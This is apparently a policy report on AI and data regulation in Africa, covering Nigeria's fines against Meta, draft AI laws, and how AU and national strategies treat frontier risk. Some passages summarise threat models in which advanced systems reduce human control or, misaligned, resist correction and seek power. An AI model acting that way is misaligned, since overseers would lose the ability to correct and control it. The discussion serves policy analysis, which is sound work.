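Two Nigerian regulators pursued Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, with very different results.

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) and its data protection commission investigated WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy for 38 months. They accused Meta of sharing users' data without authority and of treating Nigerians worse than users in countries with similar laws. According to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million*, Meta had also failed for two years to file the data audit that Nigerian rules require.

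In July 2024 Nigeria's FCCPC fined Meta $220 million, relying partly on section 104 of the competition and consumer protection act (Pulse, 2025). A privacy breach can also be a competition problem, because a company that dominates messaging can impose terms that users would refuse if they could easily leave. ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024) welcomes the link between competition and fundamental rights.

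Meta appealed, but in April 2025 a tribunal upheld the fine, set aside one of the FCCPC's orders for lack of legal basis, and gave Meta 60 days to pay (Onyekachi, 2025, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*). Payment is unconfirmed. Meta warned that it might reconsider its operations in Nigeria (Press Council, *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for 'violations'*).

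The data protection commission brought its own case under the 2023 Data Protection Act after a civil society group complained about advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It alleged that Meta had processed the data of more than 60 million Nigerians without explicit consent and had used algorithms that could expose people to financial and health risks, according to WeeTracker's *Secret Meta Deal Saw Nigeria Waive USD 32.8 M Fine*. In February 2025 the commission ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million, about 55 US cents per person, and obey eight corrective directions.

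Nigeria never collected the fine against Meta. The commission and the company signed a confidential settlement on 30 October 2025, and a federal court adopted it as a judgment four days later. The terms became public only because Premium Times obtained certified copies and reported on them in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta*.

Meta promised to process data lawfully, carry out impact assessments in Nigeria and safeguard data it sends abroad. According to PPC Land, the commission agreed not to enforce its orders or open new proceedings on the same matters. This was a poor bargain for the commission, because the Act already required nearly everything Meta promised. The commission may have feared that it would lose in court or that Facebook would leave Nigeria, but it gave up its power to punish the conduct it had complained of.

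Regulators have also fined companies with more to lose locally. In July 2025 Nigeria's data commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice ₦766 million (about $500,000). South Africa's Information Regulator fined First National Bank R1 million after a breach of clients' data (Tredger 2026, *SA's data legislation advancing but gaps remain*). The fine was a tenth of the legal maximum and trivial for a large bank.

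All of these cases concerned how companies collected, used or protected data. A data regulator can usually decide such questions from documents. But deciding whether a credit model wrongly rejects market traders requires testing the model, and most African regulators have few staff to do that.

### Turning data protection law into AI law

Some governments are adding AI rules to data protection statutes instead of passing an AI act. TechCabal reports that analysts call this a "backdoor" method.

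Angola's draft, which its data regulator opened for consultation in March 2025, is the most detailed. It would require lenders to explain the algorithm and criteria behind a credit decision and to tell applicants when a credit report caused a refusal. It would also make unauthorised data scraping (copying data in bulk from websites) a crime and ban AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

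Angola's right to avoid automated decisions also covers "semi-automated" ones, so a lender could not escape it by having an employee sign off on every rejection. But it has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires and for explicit consent. A loan is a contract, and most borrowers will tick a consent box, so lenders could escape the rule unless the regulator reads the exceptions narrowly.

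Ghana's Data Protection Bill of 2025 covers every technology that processes personal data. Automated decisions would have to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight. The Bill would also make personal data the property of the person it describes. Ownership may not protect people better, because they can sell what they own, and the Worldcoin queues showed that many would do so for little money.

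### AI bills outside Kenya and Nigeria

Only a few other governments have moved towards AI legislation, and none has finished.

| Country | Text | Main provisions | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Draft AI Development and Regulation Proclamation | Bans some systems, grades others by risk, sets criminal penalties | Tabled by June 2026; no report of passage |
| Morocco | Draft AI legislation | Would create a regulator | Under consideration in June 2026 |
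| Egypt | AI law under discussion | Not settled; its 2023 charter on responsible AI is soft law | Under consideration in June 2026 |
| Angola | Revised data protection law | AI section, including credit scoring | Public consultation in March 2025 |
| Ghana | Data Protection Bill, 2025 | Rules on automated decisions | Consultation closed in November 2025 |
| South Africa | No bill | None | Withdrew its draft policy in April 2026; action plan due by February 2027 |

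Ethiopia's draft is the closest to a full AI act, but its weakness is its choice of regulator. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) reports that the Ethiopian AI Institute's mandate already includes conducting research, developing and marketing AI products, drafting AI policy and legislation, helping the police with AI-related crime and regulating private AI development. The bill would add to its regulatory powers, so a start-up in Addis Ababa could need approval from a state competitor, a worse conflict of interest than the one in Rwanda's new agency.

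### European, American and Chinese influence

European influence on African legal texts is the easiest to trace. Since the EU adopted its data protection law in 2016, over 20 African countries have passed or drafted laws that closely resemble it, according to Pollicy (2025), a Ugandan research group. Ambrock adds that Tanzania's High Court regularly refers to EU case law.

Part of the attraction is commercial. If the European Commission issues an "adequacy" decision, recognising that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, companies can send data there freely from the EU. Kenya and the EU concluded their adequacy talks in November 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Mauritius began amending its law after 2004 to get an adequacy decision and win outsourcing work, and is still pursuing the decision.

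Germany, France, Estonia and the EU are also funding the second phase of Kenya's Digital Transformation Center, which covers AI, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Kenya's Digital Transformation Center Enters Phase II With Delivery as the Test*.

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so a country gains no similar access to the EU by copying the Act. A Kenyan company whose system produces results for use in the EU must follow the Act whatever Kenyan law requires. iAfrica reports estimates of €193,000 to €330,000 for the initial cost of compliance, more than most start-ups could pay.

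American and Chinese influence mostly takes other forms. *The Brussels effect in Africa* sorts national rules on sending data abroad into open, conditional and control models, which it associates with the United States, the EU and China. Rwanda requires organisations to get permission to store personal data abroad, which is closer to the control model than to the open one. That doesn't prove Chinese influence, since a government can adopt the same rule because of its own security concerns.

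Companies and infrastructure probably matter more than legal models. *Africa's Digital Edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026), written for the EU's foreign policy think tank, describes China, the United States, South Korea and India competing to shape African digital markets while African governments try to diversify their suppliers.

Yilma and Wodajo found that African AI documents, including the African Union's, mostly follow concepts from Western intergovernmental bodies. The AU strategy recommends considering emerging practice elsewhere, such as the EU AI Act, a Canadian act and a British AI regulation. Canada never enacted its bill, and Britain had not introduced such a regulation.

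### Should Africa copy the European model?

In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI legislation but object to how governments are writing it. Many countries have passed data protection laws without setting up or funding the regulators, and Yilma and Mutung'u expect the same to happen with AI laws. They also criticize Kenya's and Ethiopia's bills for adopting the EU's risk classes, which were designed for mature markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights.

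They want governments to start with evidence from their own countries on who uses AI in public services, who controls the data, and who is harmed when a system fails. This is good advice, and a ministry could begin by listing the AI systems the state already uses.

The Worldcoin judgment counts against the broader complaint about European law. The case depended partly on the impact assessment and the strict definition of consent, which both follow the European model. These rules worked in Nairobi because Kenya had an independent court and organisations willing to sue, which mattered more than the rules themselves. Risk classes may be harder to transfer than consent rules, because somebody has to sort thousands of products into them and keep the list current.

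### The case for strategies first

Governments that start with a strategy can act quickly, which matters when the technology changes every few months. They also avoid giving new duties to regulators who cannot carry them out. TechCabal quotes Mercy King'Ori of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying that the "institutional maturity" of most African data regulators is still quite young.

CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa* draws on a framework by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who measure how "hard" a text is on three scales: obligation (whether it binds), precision (whether people can tell what it requires) and delegation (whether a court or other body can interpret and enforce it). African AI strategies score low on all three. Kenya's Bill would score high on obligation and delegation but low on precision, because the minister would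 define the risk classes later.

Abbott and Snidal argue that states have rational grounds for choosing soft law, because it is easier to agree on, helps them manage uncertainty, and limits their sovereignty less. On this view, an AI strategy is an easy first stage in which officials try out ideas and later put the workable ones into law.

CIPIT's best African precedent is the Model Law on Access to Information, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2013. It bound no state, but CIPIT reports that it is widely credited with informing later national statutes. That credit has limits, because South Africa had already passed its own access law in 2000 and Nigeria in 2011. The model law also gave parliaments a draft they could adopt clause by clause, whereas the AU's AI strategy proposes model laws but does not contain one.

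### The case against

People harmed by an AI system cannot sue under a national AI strategy. TechCabal cites a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which found that one large Nigerian lender's approval rate was 23 per cent lower for women, although their repayment record was 17 per cent better. If the audit is right, the women's best hope of redress is the Data Protection Act, and Nigeria's AI strategy gives them no further legal claim.

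Strategies also commit governments to projects without funding them, as Kenya did with its KSh 152 billion plan. CIPIT is broadly sympathetic to soft law but warns that governments can easily ignore such texts once political attention moves on. Its example is Kenya's target for AI-related patents and copyrights, which the government set before the country's intellectual property office had explained how the law applies to AI.

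Yilma and Wodajo add that officials may write a strategy for an outside audience. In 2024 the UN was negotiating its Global Digital Compact, which covers AI among other subjects. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told African ministers that the AI strategy and a companion text would serve as "advocacy instruments" for a common African position in those talks. The first draft of the Compact came out in April, the ministers adopted the AU strategy in July, and the UN adopted the Compact in September. That timetable helps explain why the consultation on the AU text was short.

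They conclude that the strategy can hardly count as a governance instrument. This goes a little too far, since member states and donors have used the text. But it was written to influence diplomats in New York, so it was unlikely to give a procurement officer in Lusaka practical guidance.

The EU also started with a strategy, in 2018, and passed its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's 2018 plan raised the possibility of legislation to fill gaps in safety and liability law. Mauritius adopted its strategy in the same year and has no AI statute eight years later. The two differ mostly in follow-up, so a strategy that names the next legal step, the agency responsible and a date would answer much of the criticism.

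A government that cannot yet manage an AI act would do better to fund its data and consumer regulators, which already have legal powers, than to wait. It can then use their cases to learn which AI harms the law misses. Tombe similarly recommends national oversight bodies for AI, after examining the problems caused by weak institutions in Kenya and Ethiopia.

### Do people know the policies exist?

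Soft law depends partly on public pressure, which requires people to know that the rules exist. Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, surveyed students, university staff and others in five countries. Of the 156 respondents, 49 per cent were not familiar with AI policies or regulations, and only 4 per cent called themselves very familiar or expert. Asked whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, 69 per cent were unsure, 17 per cent said no and 14 per cent said yes.

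Rwanda, Kenya and Zambia had strategies by then, and Ghana had a text dated October 2022, so "yes" was a defensible answer for everyone in the sample except the Namibians, who made up about 16 per cent of it.

The survey is too small and uneven to represent Africa as a whole. Ghana accounted for 57.8 per cent of the responses, while Kenya had about eight respondents and Zambia about six. The researchers recruited a purposive sample (picked to suit the study, not at random) online through university networks. Men made up 64 per cent of respondents, and the largest age group was 18 to 24. Microsoft funded the work, though it had no obvious interest in this result.

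These flaws probably make awareness look higher than it is, because people who answer an online survey about AI education are more likely than most to have heard of an AI policy. A little-known strategy can still help officials who want a budget, but few people will press a ministry over promises they don't know about. Most respondents also said that their own institutions had no AI ethics guidelines.

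### What strategies caused

Evidence on funding and adoption is weaker still. The public funding that followed the strategies of Kenya and Nigeria is small or uncertain, and much of Rwanda's funding comes from an American foundation. Kenya's 8.1 per cent rate of AI use is a single measurement, with no figure from before the strategy to compare it with. South African banks adopted AI without a national strategy in place.

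| Development | What the strategy or policy probably added | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia's AI bill | The government presented its 2024 policy as a foundation for legislation | A 2022 regulation had already given the AI Institute the job of drafting laws |
| Rwanda's binding data-sharing agreements | The 2023 policy made data sharing a priority | Officials still had to settle what the data protection law allowed |
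| Kenya's AI Bill | Little, since the strategy put an Act later | A senator acted on gaps in existing statutes |
| Everyday use of chatbots | Little | Free products and cheap phones spread them |
| The Worldcoin and Meta cases | Nothing, since both investigations began before either country had a strategy | All of it |

According to Yilma and Wodajo, Morocco drafted AI legislation without having a strategy. Mauritius has had a strategy but no legislation, so a strategy is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI law.

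The AU's 2027 review could produce better evidence if it compared countries on one concrete outcome, such as the share of government AI purchases that included an impact assessment. Comparing countries with and without strategies would mislead, because governments that write strategies early tend to already have more capable ministries. The reviewers would need figures from before and after each country adopted its strategy, and ministries would have to start collecting them now.

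## What the African documents say about frontier risk

If a strategy leaves out a risk, no ministry has a reason to budget for it and no reviewer will ask about it. African documents on AI cover everyday misuse fairly well. They reframe extreme concentration of power as a problem of foreign companies and African data, which is probably more useful to African governments than the original concern. They describe loss of human control in some striking phrases but set almost no duties to address it.

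### Misuse and the AU's British threat list

The African Union's continental strategy has one section on AI safety and security (2.4.4.2). It defines a safe and secure system as one that intruders cannot enter, that does not leak data, and that is repaired quickly when something goes wrong. This is a definition of cybersecurity, and a model could meet it while giving users instructions for making poison gas.

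The same section lists three threats from generative AI, with a footnote to the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. British officials based that paper partly on intelligence assessments and published it in October 2023, just before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The AU's list closely follows the bullet points in the UK paper's summary.

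| Threat | British summary, 2023 | AU strategy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images; the likeliest and most damaging threats to 2025 | The same five in the same order, plus online violence against women and illegal surveillance; no ranking |
| Political | Synthetic media that weaken democracy and trust in government; likelier as more people use AI | Almost the same words; no forecast |
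| Physical | Generative AI inside physical systems, including critical infrastructure | The same, plus military systems |

The AU borrows the political threat and adapts the digital one by adding two harms that African governments and campaigners already know well. Its mention of military systems is harder to explain, because the British officials wrote twice that they had excluded military risks, and the source cited in the footnote contains nothing about AI in armies.

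The AU document also leaves out the British estimates of likelihood. British analysts attach fixed ranges to their words, so that "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent and "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50. They thought, for example, that by 2025 criminals were less likely to succeed in creating new malware than in running better scams. A minister with a small budget needs that sort of ranking more than the list of risks. But the estimates would soon have been out of date, because they looked only about 18 months ahead, to 2025, when the AU's own programme begins.

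The AU strategy omits the UK government's most serious warnings about generative AI. The UK government wrote that the technology could be used to gather knowledge about physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. It said attackers would still struggle to get components and practical skills, but that these barriers were falling. It also expected generative AI to help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and planning. The AU strategy mentions chemicals only in reference to the chemical industry.

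The weapons warning was most likely left out through hasty copying. It is the last item in a longer list further down the British paper, so a drafter working from the summary would have missed it. The AU did have relevant expertise, since the contributors included officials from its centre for research on terrorism and its police cooperation body.

Haste does not explain everything, because the drafters also left out a point that was in the summary. British officials were almost certain that generative AI would let less skilled attackers do things they could not do before. This is the main worry about frontier misuse, since each better model increases the number of people who can do serious damage. Without this point, the AU's list consists mostly of crimes that police already deal with.

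The AU's planned work has the same omission. Its proposed centre of excellence on AI safety would analyse risks under the same three headings, so a biologist worried about a laboratory in Dakar or Entebbe would have to argue that the centre's mandate covered the subject. The AU also wants states to build the capacity to "identify, protect, detect, respond and recover", which are the five functions of an American cybersecurity framework, in the same order. These functions suit a cyberattack on a ministry but are a poor guide to stopping a deliberately started epidemic.

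Kenya's strategy has a similar emphasis. It names automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance as the main misuses of AI and promises frameworks against them. Its remedies include a task force on AI-specific cyber threats. The cyber-attack disclosure in South Africa's King V covers attacks on the company, but the form would have no obvious place to report a customer who used a bank's chatbot to write scam letters.

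### Loss of human control

The AU's threat list has no entry on AI systems escaping human control because it cites only a British annex, which has no such entry either. Britain issued the annex together with two other papers, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, covered loss of control under two headings, one on how people might hand over more and more control to misaligned systems and the other on how future systems might actively reduce human control.

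The AU does, however, have passages of its own on the subject, scattered through the strategy.

A paragraph after the threat list warns of autonomous weapons and of AI that wrongly predicts a conflict. Suppose two neighbouring countries both use AI to detect signs of attack. One system mistakes a training exercise for an invasion, so its government moves troops to the border. The other country's system correctly reports the troops, and that government mobilises too. The first system then detects real troop movements that seem to confirm its original mistake. Either government could have switched its system off at any time, but both relied on a judgment that nobody could check quickly enough. The AU adapts this concern by giving it to an African body, the expert group on peace and security.

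**Human rights.** In 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted Resolution 473, which calls on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. It is the strongest African statement on the subject, but it is soft law. The AU strategy describes the resolution in its background section, but none of its recommendations takes it up. In April 2026, the AU's Peace and Security Council called for meaningful human control in a communiqué about peace and security. Most of that discussion would not cover a company that lets an AI agent run a water system.

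**Existential risk.** The strategy mentions existential risk once, in a recommendation that the African Union (AU) Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It does not define these risks or say what African delegates should ask for. The same section says that most meetings take place in rich countries, that travel is expensive and that some technical discussions are too hard to follow without more training. By the AU's own account, then, African delegates often cannot attend the meetings where it wants them to discuss what may be the largest risk.

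Diplomacy is still a reasonable way to address frontier risk, since no African regulator can inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but the diplomats have no position to defend. The AU has written one on how international law applies in cyberspace. That common position, which the strategy cites, commits the AU to specific principles such as respect for states' sovereignty. An equivalent text on advanced AI could ask for notice before a company withdraws a model, tests in African languages before release, or a part in negotiations when governments agree on limits.

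The African Union's May 2024 draft proposed an African Alliance on AI, "a political block" that would lead the continent in these debates. By July the alliance had become a coordination mechanism under the Commission. A bloc can bargain by promising or withholding its members' support, while a coordination mechanism mostly shares information. But a new bloc would have needed money and staff that the Commission already has.

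The May draft also had an annex that distinguished narrow AI, which performs a specific task, from "strong" AI, which could do everything a human mind can. The annex said that strong AI did not yet exist. The July text has no such annex, so it mentions existential risk without describing the kind of system that might cause it.

In the July text, the AU added a call for member states to develop rules for the safety and security problems of "advanced and complex AI Systems". This is the nearest the AU comes to asking governments to regulate frontier AI. The call appears in the executive summary, but no action in the main text corresponds to it. "Advanced and complex" could mean a general-purpose model, a network of face-recognition cameras or software that reads X-rays.

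A useful definition would cover any general-purpose model that a public body, bank or telecoms company builds a service on. Regulators could then ask the local company for evidence about the model, whoever made it.

The AU's proposed ethics board for "novel, large-scale AI systems" is the only check in the strategy that comes before anyone builds a system. The teams behind Nigeria's Atlas and Egypt's Karnak might well submit their systems to it, but foreign companies would have no duty to. As drafted, the board would therefore burden the developers who pose the least frontier risk.

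The Bletchley Declaration, a soft-law document that Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed in November 2023, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Kenya's national AI strategy cites the declaration, alongside a set of G7 principles, as an example of countries working together, but the passage leaves out the warning and the fact that Kenya signed. The strategy's table of key terms has entries for large and small language models but none for general-purpose or frontier AI. None of the eight public concerns that the strategy sets out to address is about a system acting against its operators' wishes.

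When Kenya's strategy discusses control, it means control over how foreign technology affects Kenyan society and the economy. Kenya wants to keep that control by developing its own AI. This is a legitimate aim, and local firms can be easier to regulate. But domestic ownership would not help if a Kenyan company lost control of its own AI system.

Nigeria's list of risks is the most direct among the national documents. It includes existential risk and systems whose goals diverge from people's values, which is close to what researchers call misalignment. The whole list came from abroad, and the document attaches no duties to either risk. The promised national framework for managing AI risk would be the natural place to add them. Rwanda's policy relies on ethical guidelines built on five broad principles. One of them, autonomy, could support a rule on human control, but medical ethicists developed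 it to protect patients' choices.

The documents that propose specific measures deal with control over ordinary AI systems. Kenya's 2026 Bill would require human oversight of high-risk AI, and King V recommends that people be able to override automated systems. Both measures depend on how an organisation uses AI, not on how capable the underlying model is. Human override is a good safeguard for a loan decision that an officer has 15 minutes to examine, but a much weaker one for an agent that takes hundreds of small actions a minute, because the person in charge will usually see a mistake only after the agent has acted on it many times.

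### Concentration of power as a question of sovereignty

The British paper warned that organisations might come to rely on AI supply chains controlled by a few firms. This warning is also missing from the AU's threat list, but in its section on data the AU observes that a few firms now have access to most of the information about Africans. The AU also worries that models trained in English spread the worldviews of rich countries, and that foreign AI may undermine national sovereignty.

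Kenya's strategy goes further, reporting widespread concern about "data colonialism" and extractive practices by large technology companies, and responding with data rules and a plan for local models. African drafters have adapted the concern about concentrated power more thoroughly than any other foreign concern about frontier AI. Researchers in California tend to imagine a company or small group using AI to seize control, while officials in Nairobi are more familiar with a company that already controls the service, holds the data and can change the price.

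The remedies deal with dependence better than with power. Storing Kenyans' data in Kenya does not give Kenya any say over what a foreign company does with its most advanced model. Competition law addresses power more directly because it can punish a dominant firm for abusing its position, as Nigeria did when it fined Meta. The AU includes competition statutes among the laws that states should enforce but does not link them to AI companies.

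Governments can also use AI to accumulate too much power, and the AU's text on this risk became weaker between May and July. The May draft recommended "effective regulatory systems for AI-based surveillance technologies", particularly those that hinder the work of rights defenders. The July text replaced this with a recommendation on children's online safety. It kept illegal surveillance on its list of threats, but that excludes any surveillance a government has made legal. Another edit changed "democratic sovereignty" to "national sovereignty" in a warning about what foreign AI could undermine.

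Government representatives reviewed the text in June, and some governments would have wanted these changes. There is no public record of who asked for them, and protecting children is a good reason for a recommendation. Still, the final strategy focuses more on power in foreign hands than on power at home. The draft offered more support to people such as a journalist whose own government tracks her with AI.

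Nigeria's list of risks includes a widening gap between people who have AI and people who do not, which concerns inequality more than unchecked power. King V recommends that each board look at its own suppliers, so it does not cover the danger of a whole industry relying on one supplier.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Large-scale misuse | Loss of human control | Extreme concentration of power |
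|---|---|---|---|
| AU strategy, 2024 | Imports cybercrime and deepfakes; ignores chemical and biological weapons | Adapts it for war; imports "existential risks" as a phrase, for diplomats | Adapts it into concern over African data and sovereignty |
| Kenya's strategy, 2025 | Imports cyberattacks and disinformation; adapts the remedy | Absent from its eight public concerns | Adapts it into "data colonialism" |
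| Kenya's AI Bill, 2026 | Duties depend on use, whatever the model can do | Imports human oversight of high-risk systems | Absent from its main duties |
| Nigeria's strategy, 2025 | Lists familiar harms | Imports existential risk and diverging goals, with no duty | Lists unequal access to AI |
| Rwanda's policy, 2023 | General ethical principles | General ethical principles | General ethical principles |
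| King V, 2025 | Adapts it to attacks on the organisation | Adapts it into staff override of automated systems | Considers one organisation's suppliers at a time |

Nearly all the cells with a working duty are in the Bill, which the Senate may shelve, or in King V, which is voluntary but backed by the stock exchange's disclosure rules.

### An older count of safety work

The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey by the Global Center on AI Governance, allows a rough comparison with the rest of the world. It found some government activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in 11 of the 41 African states it measured. People usually cite this figure as a sign that Africa is behind.

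The worldwide figure is evidence against that reading. The Government of Kenya reports that only 38 of the 138 countries in the index had taken such steps. If the two counts use the same test, 27 of the 97 countries outside Africa (27.8 per cent) had done so, compared with 26.8 per cent in Africa.

The index is now mostly of historical interest because its data come from 2021 to 2023, before the AU, Kenya and Nigeria published their strategies. It also covers much more than frontier risk. A country could count as active for setting an accuracy standard for medical software, and one weak guideline could put it in the same column as a country with a working safety institute.

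Even so, the AU could have used the index as a baseline. The May draft included a plan to measure progress partly with the index's data on more than 40 African countries, but the July text leaves that plan out.

### Speeches and strategies compared

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) is the most direct study of African governments' attention to AI risk. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, and also assesses national strategies and policy frameworks. Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full and coded it by hand because they judged the collection too small and varied for computer analysis.

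The study separates two kinds of safety. "Proximate" safety covers harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" safety covers concentrated power, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. AI-assisted biological weapons do not fit well in either group, and the AU's threat list has the same gap.

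Iluobe and Selvan gave all fourteen strategies, including the AU's, the top rating for their emphasis on development. Safety ratings varied. Nigeria and Morocco got "high", while Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania got "low". They found that governments that discussed safety mostly discussed immediate harms, and the AU and Kenyan texts support this finding.

The speeches were generally less cautious than the strategies. Nine countries have a safety rating for both. The rating for speeches was lower in four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia), higher in South Africa and the same in the other four. Ethiopia had the largest drop, from "medium-high" to "low". Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Leaders often give such speeches to attract investors, so the lower ratings may reflect the audience more than policy.

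The study has several weaknesses:

- The introduction announces strategies from twelve countries, but the methods section and the ratings cover thirteen.
- The discussion groups Ethiopia with the countries that focus on adoption, although its strategy has a "medium-high" safety rating. Rating speeches and strategies separately is reasonable, but the discussion runs the two together.
- Nigeria's strategy has the top safety rating, yet the discussion puts the country in an intermediate position.
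- Iluobe and Selvan do not list the 35 items or the strategies, so nobody can repeat the exercise. This matters for Morocco, which had no national AI strategy according to the legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo in 2025.
- They report no second coder, so there is no way to know whether another reader would have given the same ratings.
- They left out some material because of language and translation problems, which could distort the results for French- and Arabic-speaking countries.

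A more basic problem is that the ratings cannot support the main conclusion. The safety column runs from low to high and does not show whether a country was discussing proximate or structural risks, so the finding on structural risks rests on the prose alone. The column for each framework's depth is no more informative, since thirteen of the fourteen documents are rated "substantive". Nigeria's top safety rating also seems to be based on headings in its strategy. According to the study, the strategy includes a formal risk assessment framework, but there is no record of anyone using it to assess a system.

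Iluobe and Selvan conclude that structural risks seem to get "no attention at all" in existing policy. This is too strong even on their own evidence, because they also report that Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and platform power as governance problems. The AU's line on existential risk and the entries on Nigeria's list are further exceptions. Elsewhere they call structural concerns "peripheral" in the wider policy conversation, which is more accurate.

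Their explanation for the pattern is persuasive. Disinformation and biased software have identifiable victims, and regulators already have tools for dealing with them. Deepfakes also hurt politicians personally. Concentrated power and loss of control are harder to turn into policy, even for a government that takes them seriously. They also argue that large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

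The AU added online violence against women to the British list and left out weapons that no one has yet used AI to build in Africa, which fits this account. A data commissioner who receives a complaint about a deepfake knows which statute applies, but no one in the Nigerian or Rwandan government has the job of assessing what next year's models will be able to do.

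## How much frontier risk should matter to African governments

African politicians, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether governments should pay anyone to work on frontier risk. Some want to prioritize AI adoption. Others care most about the harms Africans already suffer, about dangers that cross borders, or about foreign powers using safety as a reason to keep control. Several people hold more than one of these views.

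### Adoption first

*Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate that only 53 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. A health minister whose clinics have no power at night has an obvious reason to give loss of human control over AI a low priority. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI*, Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said after the 2025 Kigali summit that African countries need to be clear about what they want to do with AI. The World Bank's chief economist gives similar advice.

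Iluobe and Selvan set out the best argument for this view, that safety is a luxury good a country buys after meeting its basic needs. They reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, and that large technology companies help make adoption look more urgent than safety. The first reply is right about disinformation, but it gives a poor country much less reason to worry about systems escaping human control, where the luxury argument is strongest.

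The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu went further in 2025, saying that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks common access to electricity. Taken literally, his statement would also rule out AI adoption strategies.

The argument also assumes that safety work slows adoption, but the evidence from 2026 points to other obstacles. Munga writes that the $60 billion Africa AI Fund had yet to take off in July, and cites an African Development Bank estimate that the continent's infrastructure financing gap is $68 billion to $100 billion a year. Safety rules did not cause either problem. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) makes the related point that the value of better AI to poorer countries depends on which constraints hold them back.

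### Harms that have already arrived

Segun and colleagues define AI safety broadly enough to include existential risk, but most of their examples involve AI already in use in Africa. Ugandan police say that facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear that the police will use the cameras against dissent. The telecoms company MTN introduced a chatbot to handle customer queries that call-centre workers used to answer. Munga also cites the exploitation of workers who label training data.

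The appeal of starting here is that a data commissioner could investigate a camera system tomorrow.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio clips worsened ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election, but the BBC article they cite is about misinformation about academic qualifications. They also mention 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in three months, but that figure includes attacks of every kind, most of which probably did little damage.

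Job losses show why a government can't fully separate present harms from future ones. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers in the country. A chatbot that answers simple questions threatens some of their jobs, while an agent that can handle a whole complaint threatens many more. A labour ministry preparing for such losses would need someone to judge what the next models will be able to do.

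### Dangers that cross borders

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest African case for worrying about frontier AI. It discusses systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and predicted they would arrive within five to ten years. In a Rwandan study, language models have already scored higher than doctors at answering written questions from health workers.

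Their argument joins a capability to a local weakness, six times over:

- **Work.** Many poorer countries compete on cheap labour. If software becomes cheaper still, foreign companies can take the work back home and automate it.
- **War.** Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. Autonomous weapons would let small groups attack on a larger scale, and AI could guide people without training towards biological weapons.
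- **Repression.** An autocrat needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that do what he wants would remove that limit, and weak courts would give his opponents little protection.
- **Manipulation.** People in several developing countries trust AI more than people in rich ones do, and adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66 per cent in 2020, against 89 per cent worldwide.
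- **Culture.** Models trained mostly on Western text, and corrected by people with Western values, could push other cultures aside.
- **Mass death.** Developers do not know how to make sure that an advanced system pursues the goals they intend, and a system with the wrong goals might resist correction and seek power.

The first five risks depend heavily on local conditions, so the claim that countries with weak institutions suffer most is plausible for them. The claim adds little to the sixth, because strong institutions would not protect a country if a misaligned system killed everyone. African governments have the same reason as any other government to care about that outcome.

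Abungu and colleagues put no probabilities on these harms, and their African evidence mostly concerns existing weaknesses rather than AI. A sceptical finance minister could accept all the evidence on corruption and war and still think AI systems capable of such harms are unlikely to appear.

### Foreign control

CIPESA (2026), a digital rights organisation for eastern and southern Africa, shared a statement that two civil society networks wrote for the UN's July meeting in Geneva. The networks say that AI has consolidated "the neocolonial structures of development" and that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. TWAILR's *TWAILing AI Governance* compares excluding poorer countries from rule-making to colonial rule. LaForge (2024) also objects to rules made in the North in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI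 Governance*.

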